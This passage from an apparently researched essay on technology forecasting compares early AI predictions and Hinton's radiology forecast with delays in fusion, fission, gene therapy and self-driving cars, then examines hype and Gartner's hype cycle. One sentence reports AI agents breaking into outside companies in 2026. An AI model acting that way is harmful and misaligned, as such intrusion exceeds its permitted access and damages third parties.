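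Minsky shared Simon's optimism. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would begin to design ever better machines around 1978. By 1970, eight years later, he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, sixteen years after his earlier date.

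In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and the quotation may be false. The same article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that Shakey, a Stanford robot, could travel around the moon for months, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. The 1967 sentence is a better example of Minsky's overpromising because he wrote it himself.

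Other leading researchers were unconvinced. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to expect more from computers. He asked, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" The Chessprogramming wiki's page *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who recalled laughing at Simon's chess prediction because "I knew too much about chess".

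The first survey of expert opinion dates from 1972. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27 per cent expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that. The 27 per cent who expected them by 1992 were wrong. The survey doesn't show what people believed in 1960, because many had already lowered their hopes by 1972.

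Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the hype if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to optimists such as Simon. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He made this judgement in hindsight and admits that he cannot be sure, but the doubts were available in print at the time.

Haigh notes that people also made overly optimistic predictions about computer graphics, databases and communication by computer, and that engineers eventually met and surpassed those predictions. Hype about a technology is thus poor evidence that it will fail. Early AI was different because its methods could not do what researchers had promised.

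### Denials that also failed

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known critic of early AI. In 1965, two years before the deadline for Simon and Newell's chess prediction, he wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". According to RealClearBooks, this was true at the time. But in 1967 an MIT program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus, and by 1972 Lighthill was comparing the best programs with county club players in England.

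Dreyfus deserves more credit than the story of his defeat suggests. Muehlhauser expected to find his 1965 paper weak but came to think it was largely right about the AI of its day, and for roughly the right reasons. Its fault was loose wording, since Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s. Read literally, some of those claims proved false once researchers had better methods.

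In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that computers could not translate, because translation requires intuition and computers cannot have any. People now use machine translation every day, whether or not it involves anything like intuition.

Lighthill's pessimistic predictions had a mixed record. He thought handwriting recognition was "completely out of reach" and doubted that machine translation would become versatile enough to sell. By the end of the 1990s, banks and post offices were using machines to read handwritten cheques and addresses, and translation software later became a mass product. But he also reported a widespread view, which proved correct, that nobody would build a highly general learning system with a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century.

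That successful forecast included a date and concerned a goal that no known method was close to reaching. The failed forecasts were based on the assumption that the limits of existing methods were permanent. Hand-written rules had failed to recognise handwriting, but this was no evidence about networks trained on thousands of examples, which nobody had yet been able to try.

### Hinton and the radiologists

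Geoffrey Hinton spent decades on neural networks while most of the field ignored them, and by 2016 the success of deep learning had proved him right. That year he told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten, a period that ended in late 2026.

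His forecast about capability was partly right, at least for single tasks. In 2017 a Stanford team reported that its model detected pneumonia in chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. In 2025 Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology. Most of them do one job, such as spotting a stroke or measuring a nodule. A model that does well on images from one hospital may also do worse on images from another.

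The forecast about jobs failed. Mousa found that American diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, 4 per cent more than in 2024, and that vacancy rates were also at a record high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 per cent more than in 2015. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, which uses AI widely, had more than 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016.

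Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That explains part of the error. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They also plan scans, advise other doctors and talk to patients. If AI makes each scan quicker to read, hospitals may order more scans, so demand for radiologists may not fall even when the software works. Before software can replace radiologists, regulators and insurers also have to accept diagnoses that no doctor has checked.

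Hinton may still prove right about the direction, since a model that could reliably read every kind of scan would put more of the job at risk than today's narrow tools do. But he also advised in 2016 that people stop training radiologists, and whether that was good advice depended on the timing. An American doctor needs about five years of training after medical school to become a radiologist, so if hospitals had stopped training them then, the shortage of 2025 would have been much worse.

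## What delayed other technologies that were promised early?

Software could read some X-rays as well as a radiologist long before any hospital could do without radiologists. Other technologies have also worked in a laboratory years before they did what people had promised. Fusion power, nuclear fission, gene therapy and self-driving cars all had early enthusiasts but have since fared very differently. We chose these four for their variety, so we can't use them to estimate how often new technologies arrive late, but we can use them to identify several causes of delay and then ask which apply to AI.

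### Fusion: five dates and five budgets

Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atoms into heavier ones, as happens in the sun. The fuel has to be so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Most researchers try to hold the plasma with magnets inside a ring-shaped chamber called a tokamak. To break even, a reactor needs a high temperature and a large enough value of n × τ, where n is the density of the plasma and τ is how long it keeps its heat. Physicists have known the approximate values needed since the 1950s.

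The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) described five possible programmes, or "Logics", and tied the date of a demonstration fusion reactor to the money available.

| Programme | Demonstration reactor running | Total cost from 1978 until then, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I: research at an arbitrary level of funding | Perhaps never | Not given |
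| II: moderate growth | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV: accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V: maximum effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Going faster would have saved money up to a point, because laboratories cost money to run every year. But it required much larger budgets at the start, and Congress never provided them. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) lists the annual funding, which from 1978 to 1998 totalled about 29 per cent of the cost of Logic III after adjusting for inflation. In 1982, Logic III called for $755 million and Congress gave the equivalent of about $322 million. In 1990, the figures were $746 million and $173 million.

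Fusion lost funding mainly because it had stopped seeming urgent. Congress's auditors warned that fusion would not solve the country's near-term or mid-term energy problems (GAO, 1979). The Department of Energy (1985) explained that the goal of a working reactor by 2000 dated from the 1970s energy crisis, and that the need had since become less urgent. Congress cut the fusion budget by about a third in 1996. In its request for that year, the Department aimed for a demonstration plant by about 2025 and a commercial one by about 2040, and warned that even these dates might slip.

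The officials of 1976 therefore didn't break a promise when 1998 passed without a reactor, since nobody had met their funding condition. It is unclear whether the money would have been enough. They expected the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, which Congress did fund, to start in mid-1981. It started in December 1982 and did not burn the fuel mixture it was designed for until 1993. Rowberg notes that researchers repeatedly postponed the experiments meant to prove that fusion was scientifically feasible.

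Even so, fusion power in tokamaks had grown by a factor of nearly a trillion in thirty years, according to Rowberg. The best machines had reached a Q of about 0.6, where Q is the fusion power produced divided by the power used to heat the plasma. A power station needs a Q above 10. It also needs ways to refuel the plasma, remove its waste and turn the heat into electricity, problems that Rowberg expected to be about as hard as the physics.

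### Which energy counts?

On 5 December 2022, scientists at the National Ignition Facility in California fired lasers at a capsule of fusion fuel. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target, and the reaction released 3.15 megajoules, about one and a half times as much. This was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than its target received, a goal scientists had pursued for decades.

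But the headline "more energy out than in" was true only of the capsule. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the fusion energy was only about 1 per cent of what the facility used. A power station would also lose more than half of the heat when turning it into electricity. If it converted 40 per cent, the reaction would need to release about 750 megajoules to replace the electricity the lasers used, roughly 240 times as much as it did. The facility has since reached 8.6 megajoules, which is still far short. Its engineers built the lasers for weapons research, without much concern for efficiency, and a power company would choose better ones.

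Two claims about fusion from 2026 can both be true because the first is about the fuel and the second is about the whole machine. Shankland (2026), writing for a fusion company in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, says that one machine has achieved net fusion energy. The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?* reports that no device has produced more electricity than it consumes.

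The largest fusion project is ITER, a tokamak that 35 countries are building in southern France. According to *World's largest engineering project begins to recreate the Sun's energy on Earth* (2025), it should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, but it will never supply electricity to the grid. When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected the first plasma in 2016. Under the current schedule, reported by the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua in *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*, research will begin in 2034, and the fuel mixture that could reach the power target will follow in 2039. Faults in the steel chamber caused part of the delay, and repairing the edges of its sections took three years. More recently, in July 2026, engineers installed the sixth of nine large modules almost half a year early.

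### Private companies' dates

In 2023, the fusion company Helion Energy, based in Washington state, agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from a plant that would be online by 2028 and produce at least 50 megawatts after a year of increasing output, according to TRT World's *Microsoft signs energy deal with nuclear fusion company Helion*. Helion had also said that its prototype, Polaris, could generate more electricity than it used as early as 2024.

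Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that Helion had weakened both promises. The company now says on its website that the plant will "begin initial operations in 2028", without defining "initial operations", and an executive has ruled out full power that year. For Polaris, the goal of "net electricity" has become "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while consuming a hundred times as much electricity as it made.

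Some physicists doubt that Helion's design can work. The design needs the fuel to stay much hotter than the electrons around it, and Karl Lackner concluded that it probably won't. Timothée Nicolas thinks some of Helion's assumptions are wrong by orders of magnitude, though he admits he is pessimistic about every fusion company. Helion replies that its machine can capture the energy before the fuel cools, and that it recovers electricity far more efficiently than older estimates assume. Helion could settle much of this argument by publishing its results, but it shares less about its research than its competitors.

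Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a tokamak called SPARC near Boston. In January 2026 its head of marketing said that fusion was "actually two years away" (Los Angeles Times' *The ‘Power Move’* (2026), a promotional article). He meant that the company would switch on SPARC in 2027. SPARC was then about 70 per cent complete. By July it was about 80 per cent complete, and the chief executive had no update on the completion date, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. At that pace the company would finish around mid-2027, if the last fifth is no harder than the rest. SPARC is a demonstration machine, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) does not expect to put power on the grid until the early 2030s.

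### Fission: cheap fuel in expensive buildings

Nuclear fission, which splits heavy atoms, had a very different history. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Critics of nuclear power have quoted him ever since, and some supporters reply that he was secretly talking about fusion, then a classified programme.

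In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the historian Thomas Wellock found no evidence in Strauss's papers that Strauss had meant fusion. The rest of the speech was about fission. A few days later, reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from atomic reactors, and he said that such cheap electricity might be "close at hand". He first spoke publicly about fusion in 1955, when he called it a very long-range prospect.

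Strauss said in the speech that he was making the prediction as a private person, and the electricity industry disowned it almost at once. The president of a Cleveland power company called it a myth because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. The objection was sound, since a company with free fuel still has to pay for the power station and the wires, and nuclear power stations are very expensive to build.

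Reactor builders also kept underestimating costs. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2008 that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost about three times their original estimates, excluding interest. Regulators tightened safety rules while many reactors were under construction, especially after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and engineers had to redo finished work. But safety rules explain only part of the increase. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in Joule in 2020 that most of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision. Builders who repeated one design did better, and in South Korea costs fell slowly over several decades.

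American companies completed none of the reactors they ordered between 1975 and the end of the century. Two later reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were expected to cost about $14 billion, but cost more than $30 billion and started about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024. Fission still became a successful technology, supplying about 9 per cent of the world's electricity and about two-thirds of France's, but it did not provide the nearly free power that was promised.

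### Gene therapy: the right gene in the wrong carrier

Gene therapy treats a disease by changing a patient's genes or adding new ones. The first approved trial began in September 1990, when doctors at the US National Institutes of Health treated Ashanti DeSilva, a four-year-old with a severe immune deficiency. She did well, but she was also taking a conventional drug, so nobody could tell how much the new genes had helped.

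Hundreds of patients joined trials over the next few years. In 1995 a panel commissioned by the institutes found that no trial had clearly shown a benefit and that researchers and their sponsors had oversold their results. W. French Anderson, who had led DeSilva's trial, acknowledged in Nature in 1998 that conclusive proof was still missing, but he predicted that gene therapy would almost certainly revolutionise medicine within 25 years.

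The hardest problem in gene therapy was getting genes into the right cells safely. Researchers used viruses as carriers because they already insert genetic material into cells. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disease, volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. His disease was mild, and he controlled it with diet and drugs. Doctors gave him a corrective gene inside a modified cold virus. His immune system reacted violently to the virus, and he died four days later.

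Investigators found that the researchers had treated Gelsinger even though his blood test results were outside the trial's limits, and had not properly reported earlier patients' side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halted the university's gene therapy trials. Investors and many researchers lost interest in the field.

A trial in Paris suggests that the long delay came from the viruses used to carry genes into patients, rather than from frightened regulators. Doctors there used a different virus to treat boys born without a working immune system, and in 2000 they reported the first clear success. But of 20 boys treated in Paris and London, five developed leukaemia and one died, because the virus had inserted the new gene next to one that can cause cancer. Looser rules would have exposed more patients to the same viruses.

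Researchers spent the next decade developing safer gene therapies. European regulators approved their first gene therapy in 2012, 22 years after DeSilva's treatment, and the FDA approved its first in 2017. By 2023, when the 25 years in Anderson's prediction ended, gene therapy could greatly help people with certain blood cancers and a few inherited diseases, including one form of blindness, but it had not revolutionised the rest of medicine.

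In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing drug they had designed in about six months for his specific mutation. He had a disease closely related to Gelsinger's. They delivered the drug in tiny particles of fat rather than in a virus.

Gene therapy still carries serious risks, and its market has been disappointing. Several patients have died of liver failure after receiving newer therapies, some of them in 2025. Treatment can cost millions of dollars per patient, and many of the diseases are so rare that companies struggle to make a profit. Bluebird bio, which had three approved gene therapies and was once worth about $10 billion, agreed in 2025 to sell itself for a tiny fraction of that.

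### Self-driving cars: the situations nobody planned for

In August 2016 Ford promised to have large numbers of fully driverless cars in a ride-hailing service in 2021. It closed its self-driving venture in 2022. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat of each car.

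Yet in October 2020, Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. The forecasters were about right on when a car could drive itself somewhere, but they badly underestimated how long it would take before one could do so almost everywhere.

Ordinary driving is repetitive, which made early progress on self-driving cars look faster than it was. A car that handled 99.9 per cent of miles correctly would look excellent in a demonstration but still make a mistake every thousand miles. American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. To match them, a developer has to handle situations so rare that test cars may never have encountered them.

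Two accidents show how software can fail in such situations. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Investigators found that the software kept changing its classification of her, and that its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at her phone. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, which is the right thing to do after most collisions, but in this case it dragged her about 20 feet.

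California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open about one of its robotaxis dragging a pedestrian. General Motors, Cruise's majority owner, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. Waymo continued, and by February 2026 said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

Waymo's researchers reported that in 56.7 million driverless miles its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. The exact figure is uncertain because the researchers work for the company and the serious crashes were few, but the difference is large. Deaths are much harder to compare. The 3/n limit on what SETI researchers can infer from silence also applies to miles driven without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation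 used this reasoning in *Driving to Safety* (2016) to calculate that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles, roughly as far as Americans drive in 20 minutes.

Unusual situations still cause trouble for self-driving cars. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars in Austin repeatedly passed stopped school buses. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road waiting for advice from remote staff.

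### Different obstacles, different delays

| Technology | Early promise | Hardest obstacle | Delay | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | US officials, 1976: demonstration reactor in 1998, if funded | Unsolved science and engineering, with too little money to work on them | 28 years and counting | No machine produces more electricity than it uses |
| Fission | Strauss, 1954: electricity too cheap to meter | Cost of construction | 72 years and counting for the price; the reactors themselves soon worked | About 9 per cent of the world's electricity |
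| Gene therapy | Anderson, 1998: a revolution in medicine within 25 years | Safe delivery of genes | 22 years from first trial to first European approval; wider revolution overdue | Approved for some cancers and rare diseases, at very high prices |
| Self-driving cars | Ford, 2016: large driverless service in 2021 | Reliability in rare situations | About five years for a large service in some cities; longer elsewhere | Driverless taxis in some cities |

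One way to distinguish these obstacles is to ask what would have happened without each one. A larger budget would probably have sped up fusion, but nobody knows by how much. More money would not have solved fission's problem, which was its high cost. Without safety regulators, gene therapists could have treated more people in 2000, but with carriers that sometimes killed them. Self-driving companies had permission to operate and billions of dollars, but rare situations still held them back.

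Regulators can cause delays on their own, as they did when they changed the rules for half-built nuclear reactors. In gene therapy and at Cruise, though, they stepped in after a technical failure that the developers had to fix anyway. Regulation often gets the blame because it is the most visible obstacle. A suspended trial gets more news coverage than years of work on a better virus for delivering genes.

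### Which obstacles does AI share?

A technology's past delay is evidence about AI only if its cause could also delay AI. By that test, fusion is a weak comparison for the AI systems people already use. Fusion companies have never sold electricity, while AI companies have many paying customers. AI researchers also learn much faster. They can train a new model, find its faults and start again within months, whereas ITER's engineers will have worked for decades before their machine burns its intended fuel.

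Fusion is more relevant to AGI, which may also depend on unsolved scientific problems. GPT-5, for example, could not store new memories. But fusion researchers know what temperature and n × τ they need, and the officials of 1976 could list 21 areas of work that a reactor still required. AI researchers have no such list and may be missing several hard steps or very few, so we can't use fusion's long delay to estimate how far away AGI is.

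AI needs expensive buildings, as fission does, and a great deal of power. If companies could no longer pay for larger data centres, progress would probably slow, much as fusion research did. American fission reactors grew more expensive as the industry gained experience, but the cost of getting work of a given quality from an AI model has fallen quickly. Rising costs are therefore more likely to limit the most ambitious new models than the use of existing ones.

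Safety concerns could delay AI as they delayed gene therapy, but the link between safety problems and delay is weaker for AI. The FDA had the power to stop trials after Gelsinger's death. When AI agents broke into outside companies in 2026, the pauses that followed were mostly the developers' decision and lasted weeks rather than years. The two cases would be much more alike if a government required approval before each AI release. Some AI products, including radiology software, already need such approval and face a similar risk of delay.

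Reliability is the obstacle that AI most clearly shares with earlier technologies. Self-driving cars are a use of AI, and their developers train them with many of the same methods as other AI systems. The problem gets worse when an AI system has to complete a long task alone. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and one error ruins the result, it will complete a 100-step task only about 37 per cent of the time. Cutting the error rate per step by a factor of ten raises that to about 90 per cent, but many customers would still find one failure in ten unacceptable.

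This calculation is too pessimistic for systems that notice and correct their own mistakes. It also matters much less when a person can easily check the result. A programmer can test code before using it, and an editor can throw away a bad draft, but a passenger cannot undo a turn into traffic. The experience of self-driving cars is therefore a good reason to expect delays where errors are dangerous and happen too fast for anyone to correct, but not in most office work.

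### Can software avoid these delays?

A strong objection is that AI is software, so its developers can copy and improve it much faster than anyone can build reactors or test medicines. When Waymo fixed the school bus fault, it could send the correction to more than 3,000 cars without bringing any to a garage, while no reactor builder can repair a whole fleet that way. A useful chatbot can also reach millions of people almost as soon as its developer releases it.

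But copying the software does not supply the permits, facilities and rules needed to use it. Waymo still opens one city at a time, because it has to test its cars on local roads, obtain permits and build places to charge and clean the cars. A hospital that buys an AI system has to decide who checks its findings and who is liable when it is wrong. Some evidence also takes years to collect, however fast the software improves. The FDA advises following patients for up to 15 years after certain gene therapies, because a cancer may take that long to appear.

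Copying the same software to every car in a fleet also spreads its mistakes, so all the cars may make the same error, whereas human drivers make different ones. This is why a single power cut could strand so many of Waymo's cars at once. A bank or hospital therefore has reason to be slower to trust one AI system with all its decisions than to hire one new employee, even if the system performs better on average.

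The objection is strongest where one person can start using AI without asking anybody, as with a chatbot on a phone, and weakest where an institution has to change its rules first. Most of the jobs people expect AI to take over are in institutions. A faster model does little to speed up those changes unless the people responsible are also willing to rely on it.

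## Why do expectations run ahead, and do they follow a regular cycle?

Most of the people who wrongly predicted when fusion, gene therapy and driverless cars would arrive seem to have believed what they said. Some promoters commit fraud, but a field can promise too much even when everyone in it is honest. Researchers who study how this happens call their subject the sociology of expectations. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) sets out its main idea, which is that people act on what they expect of a technology, so their expectations help to decide what becomes of it.

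### How honest people overpromise

*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that promises matter most before a product reaches the market. At that stage nobody can show that the product is useful, but the work still needs funding, so researchers have little to offer funders except predictions of what the product will do.

Harro van Lente's 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*, describes a cycle that technological promises tend to follow. A researcher makes a general promise, such as cheap power. Funders who like it turn it into requirements, such as reaching a certain temperature by a certain year. The researcher did not have to make the promise, but now has to meet it because people have paid for it. When the results come in, everyone compares them with the requirements. The researchers then strengthen, qualify or withdraw the promise, and the next round begins.

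Competition for funding makes it hard for laboratories to qualify their promises. If one laboratory promises a result in ten years and another in twenty, the second may just look slower. Its director can doubt the shorter estimate and still feel obliged to match it, because the money may otherwise go elsewhere.

Funders can even produce an overpromise just by choosing the shortest of several honest estimates. Suppose ten teams estimate the length of a project that will take 10 years, and each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 5 and 15 years. The teams are right on average, but a funder who always picks the shortest estimate will be promised about 5.9 years on average, and the project will finish about four years late. The astronomers who found BLC1 faced the same problem when they picked the most alien-looking of four million signals.

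Doubts also get lost as a claim passes between people. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the engineers closest to the work knew its weaknesses, while managers and users one step away were more confident. Investors and journalists often hear from people like these managers and users, who can sincerely repeat a claim without knowing what worries the engineers.

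### The superconductor rush of 1987

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance. Until 1986, every known superconductor worked only within about 23 degrees of absolute zero, so engineers usually cooled it with liquid helium. That year Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity in a ceramic at about 35 degrees above absolute zero. Early in 1987, teams led by Paul Chu in Houston and Maw-Kuen Wu in Alabama reached 93 degrees above absolute zero with another ceramic. Liquid nitrogen, which is far cheaper than liquid helium, can keep a material that cold.

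Other laboratories soon confirmed the result. In March about 2,000 physicists crowded into a New York hotel for a session that lasted until after three in the morning. Magazines wrote about floating trains and power lines that wasted no electricity, and Time put superconductors on its cover in May.

The United States and Japan each came to treat the other's plans as a reason to spend more. In July, President Reagan told a conference in Washington that the discoveries had brought the world to the threshold of a new age, and he announced a national programme that included about $150 million of military research over three years. The organisers kept foreign scientists out because officials feared that Japanese companies would be first to sell products. The following year, Japanese companies and their government set up a joint research centre.

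The US Department of Energy also opened three centres where its laboratories would develop products with companies. Researchers who had promised applications now had to deliver them, and they first needed wire. But the ceramics were brittle, and current passed poorly from one crystal to the next. Engineers took many years to make long, flexible tapes. Power companies then installed a few short cables, but they never built the grid that would waste no electricity.

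The physicists had measured the temperature correctly, but it was a mistake to infer from it that products would follow soon. Almost forty years later, Commonwealth Fusion Systems is using tape made from a close relative of the 1987 ceramic in the magnets of its fusion machine, SPARC.

### What hype buys and what it costs

Shared expectations can help people who have never met work towards the same goal. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. His prediction held for decades partly because the industry planned around it. From the 1990s, chip companies published joint roadmaps of what their suppliers would need to achieve, and by when. A lens maker could then invest in equipment for chips that did not yet exist, because it expected the rest of the industry to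 be ready.

Moore had evidence for his trend, so his prediction was not hype, but hype can have some of the same effects with less evidence. In 1987 it brought money and physicists into superconductor research, and some of the people who stayed eventually made superconducting tape. They might never have entered the field if its researchers had promised only what they could prove.

But when results disappoint, funders may leave the whole field, including people who promised little. The collapse of expert systems drove funders away from other AI researchers too. Hype can also draw attention away from duller and possibly more useful technologies. In the 1980s politicians and journalists talked far more about industrial robots than about programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery, although the controllers arguably changed more factories.

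### Gartner's five stages

Many people now regard disappointment as a phase that a technology goes through on its way to success. The idea comes largely from Gartner, an American technology advisory firm, whose analyst Jackie Fenn published the first "hype cycle" in 1995. According to the technology writer David Gerard, she adapted it from a 1992 article by Howard Fosdick, who had observed that publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology is useful.

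The curve climbs steeply, drops, and then climbs again more gently until it levels off. Gartner divides it into five stages.

| Stage | What happens, according to Gartner |
|---|---|
| Innovation trigger | A possible breakthrough attracts publicity, often before any usable product exists |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Some success stories appear, often alongside scores of failures; some companies act, but many do not |
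| Trough of disillusionment | Trials fail to deliver and interest fades; some producers fail, and investment continues only if the survivors satisfy early customers |
| Slope of enlightenment | More companies understand what the technology is good for, and improved versions appear |
| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream adoption takes off, and the benefits are clear |

Fenn had John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* in mind when she named the stages. Bunyan's hero sinks into the Slough of Despond early in his journey and still reaches the Celestial City, but technologies don't always recover from disillusionment.

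She first meant the chart as a warning to buyers. Over time, Gartner also began to present the trough as a good time to invest, according to *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter in Pollock and Williams's *After Hype* (2026). Gartner reserves its full hype cycle research for paying clients, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that hype follows a pattern its analysts can read.

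Gartner's hype cycle curve combines two theories, which *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) examines separately. One is that excitement rises and falls. The other is the S-curve, on which a technology's performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off. The chart draws excitement and performance as one line, though they have no common unit. The line's height mostly reflects how much people expect on the left, and how well the technology works on the right. Engineers can steadily improve a technology during years when the public has lost interest, and a single line cannot show both trends.

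### Do technologies follow the curve?

Steinert and Leifer then compared the model with several years of Gartner's own reports, and the technologies' movements did not match it well. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looked for the cycle in Gartner's databases and reported "incongruences". The model should have fit this evidence unusually well, because Gartner's analysts had chosen the technologies and judged their progress with its curve in mind.

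In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) studied internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity in more depth. All three were hyped, but the peaks and the disappointments afterwards differed in shape and length. These differences cast doubt on a standard curve, although a study of three hyped fields cannot show how many technologies escape hype altogether.

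In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. Of the more than 200 technologies on the charts, more than 50 appeared in only one year. About a fifth of those that Gartner tracked for several years became obsolete before they had any mainstream success. Gartner spotted only a handful early that then moved through the stages of the hype cycle in roughly the right order, including cloud computing and 3D printing.

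Mullany concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". His counts are better evidence about Gartner's charts than about the technologies, because Gartner may drop a technology after renaming it or losing interest in it. Gartner also added some important technologies to the charts late. Gerard notes that smartphones appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006, apparently without having passed through a peak.

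The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through excitement, disappointment and then wide adoption. It also estimated that about six in ten of the technologies that fall into the trough of disappointment do not recover. If both estimates cover the same technologies, about 50 out of every 100 fall into the trough, of which 20 recover and 30 do not. Many of the other 50 spread without a dramatic loss of faith.

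These figures are rough because they depend on which technologies the newspaper counted as breakthroughs and how long it waited for a recovery. High-temperature superconductors would have looked like a failure in 2005, but fusion companies now buy large quantities of tape made from them. A longer wait can only add recoveries, so six in ten may be too high for the share that never recover. Even so, a technology in the trough seems at least as likely to stay there as to climb out, whereas Gartner's curve rises smoothly after the trough.

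Another difficulty is that Gartner's analysts decide a technology's position on the curve by discussion rather than measurement. They told Pollock and Williams that they "haggle" and even "fight" over it. Arguing may well improve their judgement, but an outsider cannot repeat the process as they could repeat a measurement.

A technology's position on the hype cycle also depends on what the analysts choose to plot. In 2025 Gartner put generative AI, which produces text and images, in the trough and AI agents at the peak, though many of those agents run on the same models that generate the text. The chart therefore has no single position for "AI" as a whole.

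The chart may also affect the technologies on it. Pollock and Williams, who have studied Gartner and its rivals for more than twenty years, argue that hype has become a business of its own. Analysts sell charts and rankings, and consultants coach start-ups on how to impress the analysts. If enough companies buy a technology because it has reached the trough, their money could help cause the recovery the chart led them to expect. The chapter on managed hype says researchers have barely studied such effects.

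Pollock and Williams want to found a field of "hype studies". They think that analysts now restrain some promises, for instance by asking a start-up whether it has paying customers. But they found no substantial evidence that this has restrained the boldest promoters, and they warn that rankings can create new hype.

### Why famous recoveries mislead

The hype cycle most comforts people whose technology has just failed. Gerard says promoters of Bitcoin and blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind it, used the chart to present each setback as a step towards success. They liked to compare Bitcoin with the internet, which had recovered after disappointing people. He replies that when a technology is in the trough, there is no evidence yet that it will recover.

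Survivorship bias affects which technologies people remember. The internet's recovery is famous, but few people tell the story of 3D television, which manufacturers promoted heavily around 2010 and had mostly abandoned by 2017. An observer could see that internet companies were in trouble in 2001 and that 3D television was in trouble in 2013, but could not tell from the disappointment which technology would recover.

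Fosdick's article contained a better guide, which the curve leaves out. He looked for early users who could say "it works, because it worked for us". More and more people shopped online in 2001 even as online shops failed, whereas owners of 3D televisions lost interest in the glasses. An investor could have checked either without a theory of cycles. Gartner has since allowed for technologies that become "obsolete before plateau", which is sensible but makes the model harder to test, because the curve no longer predicts whether a technology will recover or fail after a disappointment.

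For AI too, how customers use a system and whether they keep paying for it are more informative than its supposed place on the hype curve. Disappointment with a chatbot or an agent would not be a sign that a recovery was coming, and enthusiasm does not mean that a collapse must follow.

### Are warnings about AI a kind of advertising?

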